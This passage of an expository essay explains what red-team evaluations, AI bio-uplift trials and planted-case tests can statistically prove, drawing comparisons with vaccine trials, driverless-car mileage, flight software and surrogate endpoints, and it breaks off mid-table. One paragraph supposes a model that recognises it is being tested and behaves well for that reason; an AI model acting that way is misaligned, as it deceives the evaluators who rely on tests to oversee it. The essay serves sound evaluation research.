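AI developers often report that a model produced no harmful output in some set of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should change anyone's mind. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often they will succeed: an elevated rate p, and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

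Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

The new odds that the rate is elevated are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the acceptable rate is half that, and an evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely. A clean run, with no harmful outputs, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7%. If the elevated rate is instead 1 in 1,000, and the acceptable rate is still half that, a clean run gives a ratio of 0.77 and lowers the probability only to 44%. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete all 520 prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time.

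Turning the formula round gives the number of trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

If an evaluator can run at most N trials, the lowest rate at which a clean result can meet the threshold is −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 trials, a threshold of 0.5 and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, this boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For any rarer harm, a perfect score on a benchmark of that size would not halve the odds that the rate is elevated. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

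Kaur derives the threshold from the loss each kind of mistake would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L, so the threshold is 1/L divided by the prior odds. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio below 0.01 to release the model.

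The table gives Kaur's sample sizes when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halve the odds of an elevated rate** | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| **Happen less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate** | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| **Cut the odds by a factor of 10** | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
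| **Cut the odds by a factor of 100** | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% row repeats the rule of three. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every row at 1 in 100 but only for the first row at 1 in 1,000.

Rarity affects these numbers much more than how bad the regulator considers an unsafe release compared with a delay. If the regulator considered an unsafe release 10,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, the required number of trials would only double, because it grows with the logarithm of this ratio. If the harm were 100 times rarer, the number would grow a hundredfold.

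Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when the elevated rate is above about 1 in 750. The claim is correct but easy to misread. Kaur's main example uses an elevated rate of 1 in 100, at which a tester would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than seeing none. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced example settles it, while a clean run provides very little evidence.

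### Independence and resemblance to real use

The boundary depends on an assumed budget of 100,000 trials. Automated prompts are easy to run in large numbers, and with 10 million trials the boundary would fall to about 1 in 7 million. The calculation also depends on the assumptions that the trials are independent and that the harm rate is the same in the test as in use, which are a harder problem than the budget.

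Benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean run more likely at a given harm rate, and therefore weaker evidence that the harm is rare.

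The same difficulty arises when testers sample several responses to each prompt. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur could calculate an interval for the share of prompts that ever produce a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

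Trials could be far more correlated than this if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. All the trials then depend on one fact about the model, and thousands of trials without harm may provide little more evidence than one.

Even independent test cases are not enough if the prompts differ from real ones. If a model misbehaves only in very long conversations, a million harmless answers to single questions would set no upper limit on the harm rate in those conversations. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real queries. This does not discredit the benchmarks, which were meant to resemble attacks, whereas the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. No large public collection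 of real attacks exists for comparison, and Kaur reasonably considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Evaluators can also get more information from each trial. Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled team's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends. One failed campaign would lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, matching this would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts. The gain disappears if the team breaks acceptable models as often as unsafe ones, so evaluators need to know how it performs against both. Kaur found that developers almost never report this.

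### Vaccines

Trials with thousands of participants can miss a harm of around 1 in 10,000. In 1999, Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, about a year after its approval in the United States. It had caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants by most later estimates. The trials before approval had recorded 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 controls, a difference that chance could easily explain.

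The makers of the next two vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, mainly to look for this complication. Vesikari and colleagues (2006) reported Merck's trial of RotaTeq in 68,038 infants, with 6 cases in the vaccine group and 5 in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.4 to 6.4. Ruiz-Palacios and colleagues (2006) reported GlaxoSmithKline's trial of Rotarix in 63,225 infants, with 6 cases in the vaccine group and 7 in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

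These results were reassuring, but less conclusive than the size of the trials suggests. The confidence interval in the Rotarix trial included an excess of about 2 cases per 10,000 infants, more than the excess that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. Merck had a better argument for its vaccine, RotaTeq. RotaShield's cases had clustered in the two weeks after the first dose, and no infant had intussusception within 42 days of a first dose of RotaTeq. Knowing when the harm was likely to occur made a small number of cases more informative.

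Monitoring after approval found that both vaccines probably cause a few cases, very roughly 1 to 5 per 100,000 infants. Neither trial could have detected an excess that small. Health authorities kept both in use because the vaccines prevent far more cases of serious illness than they cause.

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers. Demonstrating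 a 20% improvement on human drivers with 80% power takes 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company adds about 50 million miles every quarter, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million.

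The 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so the comparison has to include this death. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

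The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with the 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo's results in Atlanta show how quickly the evidence weakens as crashes become more severe. Its safety data to March 2026 cover 5.4 million miles there. At human drivers' crash rates, its cars would have had about 36 injury crashes and 1.2 serious ones. They had 5 injury crashes and no serious ones. Chance cannot plausibly explain so few injury crashes, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes 29% of the time.

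Waymo calculates these comparisons itself, though it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Clubic notes that the study covered 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, and that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers.

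In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open, which remains a fair position on deaths. That may soon change, because Kalra and Paddock's largest figures assume a modest improvement, and large improvements are easier to detect. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, they would be expected to be involved in about 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles, with an 87% chance of two or fewer, which is few enough to rule out the human rate. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027.

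This estimate uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also combines miles driven with many software versions. If an update introduced a new fault, the older miles would provide little evidence about it, and every car in the fleet would have the fault at once.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation regulators usually require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this for flight software would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

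Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that engineers could not avoid the testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. Three versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but showing independence at the required level would take as much testing as before. Independence was already in doubt, because Knight and Leveson had found in a 1986 experiment that 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

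Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and an engineer began with no view about its failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

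T / (T + t).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next year. An engineer who has tested a program for a few thousand hours can be confident that it will run for a billion hours without failing only if nearly all of that confidence comes from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or a mathematical proof. The same applies to a developer that tests a model for a few weeks and then releases it for a year of far heavier use.

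### What a service with a billion users can count

After release, a popular service produces far more data than any test. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and a certain harm befalls 1 in 10 million of them each week. That is 100 harms a week, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If the developer randomly gave half its users a safeguard that halved the harm, it would need about 470 million people in each group, so a single week would be enough. Before release, it would need 30 million weeks of use by test subjects just to expect three harms. (The developer would still have to find out about the harms.)

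These numbers do not help with a disaster that would happen only once. If a billion people use the service for a year and no disaster follows, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the yearly risk from each user. If a billion people use it again the next year, the expected number of disasters could be as high as three. The bound would be the same with a thousand users or eight billion, so a year without a disaster can't rule out an average of three a year.

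Only more years without a disaster would lower that figure. After ten such years, the bound would be 0.3 disasters a year, which still allows about a one in four chance of at least one in the following year. This assumes that the risk stays constant, but the developer would have replaced the model many times in ten years.

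## Experiments with substitutes for harms that cannot ethically be caused

When an experiment would injure people, researchers can often use a substitute. Engineers crash cars with dummies in the seats, and toxicologists give rats much higher doses of a chemical than any person would swallow. They then have to show that what happened to the dummy or the rat would also happen to a person. AI developers face the same problem when they test for grave harms, such as those caused by weapons.

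### What researchers may not do

The direct way to test a treatment for nerve-agent poisoning would be to poison volunteers and treat half of them. FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), usually called the Animal Rule, treats such a study as unethical if the substance could kill or permanently disable healthy people. Whether deliberate exposure is ethical depends on how serious the harm is and whether doctors can undo it. Researchers do infect volunteers with malaria, for example, because they can cure it. FDA expected most cases to be easy to judge but foresaw harder ones, such as giving people a dose believed to be too small to hurt them.

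An AI developer cannot ethically test whether a model helps people build weapons by giving it to volunteers and counting how many succeed, even with the volunteers' consent. Volunteers can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of the people a weapon might kill, and those who succeeded would still know how to build one after the experiment.

Withholding a warning to see who gets hurt is also wrong, even though it would be the cleanest way to check whether the warning was right. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, to observe the course of the disease. The study continued for more than two decades after penicillin became the standard cure. A developer that saw a user planning an attack and kept quiet to learn whether its filter was accurate would be doing much the same.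 Randomised trials are different as long as nobody knows which group is better off. In the NHS-Galleri trial, the laboratory left the control group's blood untested, so nobody withheld a positive result.

When researchers cannot ethically cause a harm, they can study it indirectly by replacing the people with other subjects, usually animals, or by replacing the harm with an earlier event that hurts nobody.

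### The Animal Rule

The FDA wrote the Animal Rule for drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances, proposing it in 1999 and finalizing it in 2002, after the anthrax attacks in the United States. Under the rule, a company may use animal studies to show that its product works if a human trial would be unethical and a field trial after an accident or attack isn't feasible. The company must still show that the product is safe in people, which it can usually do with healthy volunteers.

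FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* sets out four conditions for relying on the animal evidence:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as people do, or in a single species that researchers have studied well enough to trust.
3. The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
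4. Researchers know enough about how the product behaves in animals and in people to choose a dose that should work in people.

The first condition is stricter than the usual standard for drugs. FDA does not normally ask how a drug works, and it points out that doctors used quinine and the smallpox vaccine before anyone accepted that germs cause disease. The mechanism hardly matters when a human trial shows the benefit directly, but it is a large part of the reason to expect a result in monkeys to hold in people.

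One commenter asked FDA to drop the requirement for a second species and accept repeated studies in one. FDA kept the requirement for most cases, because many treatments that work in animals have failed in people. Repeating a study in the same species makes the finding about that species more certain but no more relevant to humans.

After approval, the company must also study the product in people once that becomes feasible and ethical, and it must submit a plan for doing so with its application. FDA acknowledged in 2002 that these studies would normally happen only if an emergency required the product's use. The company must also inform patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness came only from animals. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* now lists 19 approvals, including treatments for anthrax, plague, cyanide poisoning and radiation sickness. One is for tecovirimat, a smallpox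 drug that investigators were later able to test in people with a related disease.

### Tecovirimat

No one is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, but the virus still exists and governments worry that someone could release it. The drug tecovirimat blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body. The FDA approved it in July 2018. According to ACCP's *FDA Approves TPOXX (Tecovirimat) for the Treatment of Human Smallpox Disease*, the evidence that it worked came from monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses. *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, cites four studies of monkeys with lethal infections and safety data from 359 healthy adults.

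Russo, Grosenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, exposed 62 macaques to a normally lethal dose of monkeypox virus, which causes mpox. Of the 54 animals assigned to tecovirimat, 49 survived, compared with 2 of the 8 given a placebo. Every animal that began treatment within five days of infection survived. Among those due to begin between day 5 and day 8, 19 of 24 survived, but starting that late did much less to limit how ill they became.

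When mpox spread around the world in 2022, investigators could finally give tecovirimat to infected people. The first trial to report, PALM007, randomly assigned 597 hospital patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo to the drug or a placebo. *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that almost two thirds of the patients were children and about the same share had severe disease. Skin lesions healed after a median of 7 days with the drug and 8 with the placebo. The hazard ratio, which is above 1 if patients on the drug recover faster, was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31).

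*Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, February 2026) reports the second trial, STOMP. The trial randomised 412 adults with a milder type of mpox to the drug or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. The main analysis covered the 336 who had confirmed mpox and active lesions. By day 29, 83% of those on the drug and 84% of those on the placebo had recovered, and the hazard ratio was 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31). The drug did not noticeably reduce pain or clear the virus sooner. Both trials' intervals end at 1.31, so neither result fits easily with the drug speeding recovery by more than about a third.

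In CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*, the STOMP investigator Joseph Eron says that scientists widely expected tecovirimat to work against mpox. Its approval for smallpox relied on two assumptions, that a drug which protects monkeys will protect people and that a drug which works against monkeypox will work against smallpox. The trials tested the first assumption almost in isolation, since the monkeys and the patients had the same virus. The trials did not find the benefit that the monkey studies had suggested, which is a good reason to be less confident that the drug would work against smallpox in people.

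The human trials do not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, partly because they measured a different outcome from the monkey studies. The drug's main benefit in monkeys was survival, and mpox killed too few patients to test that. Five people died in each group of PALM007, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the death rates runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.5, and a drug that cut deaths by two thirds could have produced this result. NIAID's *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025) notes that smallpox is typically far more serious than mpox, and that the STOMP investigators gave the drug to everyone with severe disease instead of randomising them. This was humane, but it left out of the randomised comparison the patients in whom a large benefit would have been easiest to see.

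Some animal evidence also concerns smallpox itself. *Smallpox lesion characterization in placebo-treated and tecovirimat-treated macaques* describes a blinded experiment in which 18 macaques were infected with the smallpox virus and began treatment two or four days later. According to Russo and colleagues, earlier studies in infected monkeys, including some with this virus, showed strong protection.

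Patients in the human trials may have received tecovirimat too late. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, infected 32 macaques and started treatment on day 2, 5 or 9, or not at all. Only 2 of the 8 animals treated from day 2 developed lesions that progressed beyond the first stage. Treatment from day 5 also reduced lesions, but treatment from day 9, when the illness peaked, had no clear effect. Patients in the human trials had already been ill for a median of six days (PALM007) or eight (STOMP). The drug didn't make lesions heal sooner in any group of monkeys, so healing time may have been a poor outcome to measure in people.

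SIGA funded this study and employed several of its authors, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. The explanation also came after the trials had failed. But a 2023 modelling study, *Early administration of tecovirimat shortens the time to mpox clearance*, had already predicted that the drug would help if patients took it before the amount of virus peaked, about two days after symptoms begin. PALM007 supports this only weakly. Patients who started within seven days of their first symptoms had a hazard ratio of 1.16, compared with 1.00 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low doses seem a less likely explanation. About a third of PALM007's patients had less drug in their blood than the minimum thought effective, but those with more did not heal faster.

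If timing is the explanation, the monkeys were an adequate model, but the experiments poorly matched how doctors would use the drug. That mismatch would still matter in a smallpox attack, when many people would seek help only after falling ill. Timothy Wilkin, who led STOMP, wrote in a commentary on PALM007 that the Animal Rule may still be the best option for such drugs. He added that investigators may need to start field trials quickly when an outbreak makes them possible.

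### Surrogate outcomes

The other approach keeps the human subjects but measures a surrogate outcome, which is milder than the harm or happens before it, like the stage at diagnosis in the NHS-Galleri trial. The two kinds of substitute can also support each other. FDA gives the example of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic it approved in 2000 for people who had inhaled anthrax. In human studies, the drug reached blood concentrations that were associated with survival in infected animals, so the concentration served as a surrogate for survival.

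Prentice set out the standard requirements in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A trial that uses the surrogate should give a valid answer to whether the treatment affects the true outcome at all. Statisticians usually break this down into four criteria:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate.

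The last criterion is the hardest to meet. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient received, it requires that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The criterion requires that, once investigators know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had gives them no further information about the patient's chance of the true outcome. A surrogate can predict death very well in untreated patients and still fail it.

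The best-known failure of a surrogate came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The investigators first gave patients the drugs and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the effect on the surrogate was almost guaranteed. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

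The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could probably also trigger fatal rhythms in damaged hearts, an effect that the count of extra beats did not capture. Anyone who had relied on this surrogate would have concluded that the drugs saved lives, when they more than doubled the death rate.

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets described several ways a surrogate can fail to predict a treatment's effect on the real outcome. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease and not a cause of the harm, so removing it does not reduce the harm. The disease may cause harm by several routes, of which the treatment blocks only one. Or the treatment may have other effects that the surrogate does not reflect. Those effects can be good or bad, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged may still change the outcome.

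Investigators can check a surrogate only if they can also observe the true outcome. Ideally, they compare many trials that measured both, to see whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. Investigators in the arrhythmia trial could detect a bad surrogate because 89 people died in less than a year. Nobody can make this comparison for a harm that has never happened.

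### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task related to harm. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI and compare the results. In trials about weapons, they substitute students for attackers and a harmless task for the attack.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find.

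Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus, and the middle three formed the core sequence.

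The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. They told participants the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and they included irrelevant items in the list of available materials. One group could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The other could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants received four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

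Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Nine completions are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, a trial this large has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take about 1,600.

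The trial rules out a very large effect. Only 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the sequence in eight weeks, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the true rate. This is reassuring about the average novice with a mid-2025 model and two months, but a catastrophe may require only a few people to succeed.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the combined data from all five tasks, including the easier ones that many people finished. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) Given the model's assumptions, there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it gains precision by assuming that the effects on different tasks are related. The best guess is a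 modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people begin and keep going more than it helped them finish. Some of them might have finished if they had a few more months, which a real attacker could take.

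The logs also show that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, which may help explain why they helped so little despite beating experts on biology benchmarks. People with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Trials on computers and on paper

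AI models have improved since the summer of 2025, but no comparable laboratory trial with a newer model seems to have been published. The more recent evidence comes from computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks in biology, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible, but the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is weak evidence for it, because the first figure compares accuracy on questions and the second compares completion of a laboratory procedure.

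In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon model before its release. They gave people with some basic scientific training a fictional attacker's persona and asked them to write an attack plan. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then graded each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated how likely it was to succeed.

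The study separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. One group planned with the model and another without it. A third group planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, although the model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in other domains too. An evaluator who had graded only the model's answers would have missed this difference between good instructions and better plans, which arises because people can often find similar information elsewhere or may not use what they are given.

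Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so any improvement from revising with the model could be partly due to the extra day. The comparison between people who planned with and without the model from the start does not have this problem.

### Persuasion

Some experiments need no substitute because the outcome they measure, such as a donation, harms nobody. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The AI was nearly three times as effective.

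An experiment that measures whether people donate money after a conversation measures the true outcome for fundraising. For fraud, donating is a fairly close surrogate, since a fraud victim also hands over money after a conversation. But a fraudster has additional problems, such as receiving the money without getting caught, and people may be more suspicious of a stranger's investment scheme than of an appeal for donations. Investigators can study fraud victims afterwards, so they could eventually find out how well the experiment predicts fraud, whereas they can't check in this way how well a laboratory task predicts a pandemic.

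### From a completed task to mass harm

Someone who completes the tasks in the laboratory trial would still have much more to do before they could kill anyone. The table lists the main steps in a biological attack and the evidence from trials about AI's effect on each.

| Step | Evidence about the effect of AI |
|---|---|
| **Deciding to cause mass harm** | None, because researchers assign the goal |
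| **Making a plan** | Experts' grades of written plans |
| **Obtaining materials** | Experts' grades of written plans; Hong and colleagues' participants could order from a stocked laboratory |
| **Doing the laboratory work** | One large trial with harmless materials, and computer-based tasks |
| **Turning the product into a weapon** | Experts' grades of written plans |
| **Using it without being stopped** | Experts' grades of written plans |
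| **Causing mass casualties** | Experts' estimates, which nobody has checked against real attacks |

The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on. If AI made each of five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it could therefore make the whole sequence 5.4 times as likely. The improvements may not multiply like this, because the people who succeed at one step with AI may be those who would have succeeded at the next one anyway. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, which is no more than the increase for a typical single task, but the interval was too wide to show whether the improvements multiply.

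The same table shows how far uplift trials are from meeting Prentice's criteria. Nobody knows how strongly success at the laboratory tasks predicts an attack, because there are no attacks to compare it with. AI could also change the risk in ways that the tasks do not measure. It might raise the risk by helping someone find accomplices or choose a more vulnerable target, even if it made no difference in the laboratory. It might also lower the risk if an attacker's conversations alerted the developer or gave investigators evidence.

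### The case for uplift trials, and the objections

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (Two of the paper's authors, Hong and Roberts-Gaal, also worked on the laboratory trial.) Paskov, Wei and colleagues argue that such trials provide evidence about what a system causes people to do, which most AI evaluations lack. Benchmarks mostly compare models with one another. A model's score on a virology test does not show whether a novice will ask the model the right questions, notice its mistakes or manage to carry out its advice. These problems seem to have mattered a good deal in the laboratory trial.

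A trial also has a control group. Without one, evaluators can easily credit a model with helping people do things they could have done with a search engine.

The main practical objection is that trials cost too much and take too long. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but to repeat a trial, one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants". The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. The system can also change during a trial. A cybersecurity researcher described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers until the trial ends.

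As AI spreads into ordinary software, it is becoming harder to keep the control group from using it. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's laptops, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have the AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

A more serious objection is that the participants do not represent the people who might cause harm. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, and students differ from them in motivation and persistence. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, recruited mostly by convenience. A trial of that size can estimate the effect on an average participant, but the danger may come from one unusually capable person in many thousands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests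 that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Participants may also be worse at using AI than people will be a year or two after a model's release, so a trial could understate how much the model will help people later.

Finally, each trial covers only some of the ways to cause harm. Researchers have to restrict what participants may attempt in order to compare them, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on another. They could test more routes cheaply by sharing standard tasks, and learn more from each trial by recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also recommends staggered releases. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and if they chose the order by chance, researchers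 could compare outcomes in the two groups. This might reveal a difference in actual losses from fraud, but there would almost certainly be no biological attacks in either group to compare.

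## Checking a test on planted cases

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help, but not whether an evaluation would detect a dangerous model. To test that, evaluators need models they know are dangerous, which they can build if too few exist. They mix these with ordinary models, hide the labels from the testers, and count how many of each kind the testers flag. The known dangerous models serve as what laboratories call positive controls.

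When real cases are scarce, an evaluator can plant about 35, enough for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity, plus some sound ones for comparison, instead of following hundreds of thousands of ordinary cases to find that many real ones. But because the evaluator chooses the mix, planted cases can't show how common the condition is, and the positive predictive value in the experiment doesn't carry over to real use.

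The simplest use of a planted case is to check that the test works at all. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested whether a language model's output at one point in a text could depend on later words, which it should not. The researchers also injected 24 faults into the models and accepted a clean verdict only if their test found the faults in the same loaded copy. Without this check, they would have published three false clean verdicts on models that had loaded in a broken state.

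### Detection rate and false-flag rate

Suppose a procedure flags 90% of planted cases. A clean result then divides the odds of the condition by

share of sound cases cleared / share of planted cases missed.

The denominator is 10%, but the numerator depends on how the procedure treats sound cases.

| Sound cases flagged | A clean result divides the odds by | A flag multiplies the odds by |
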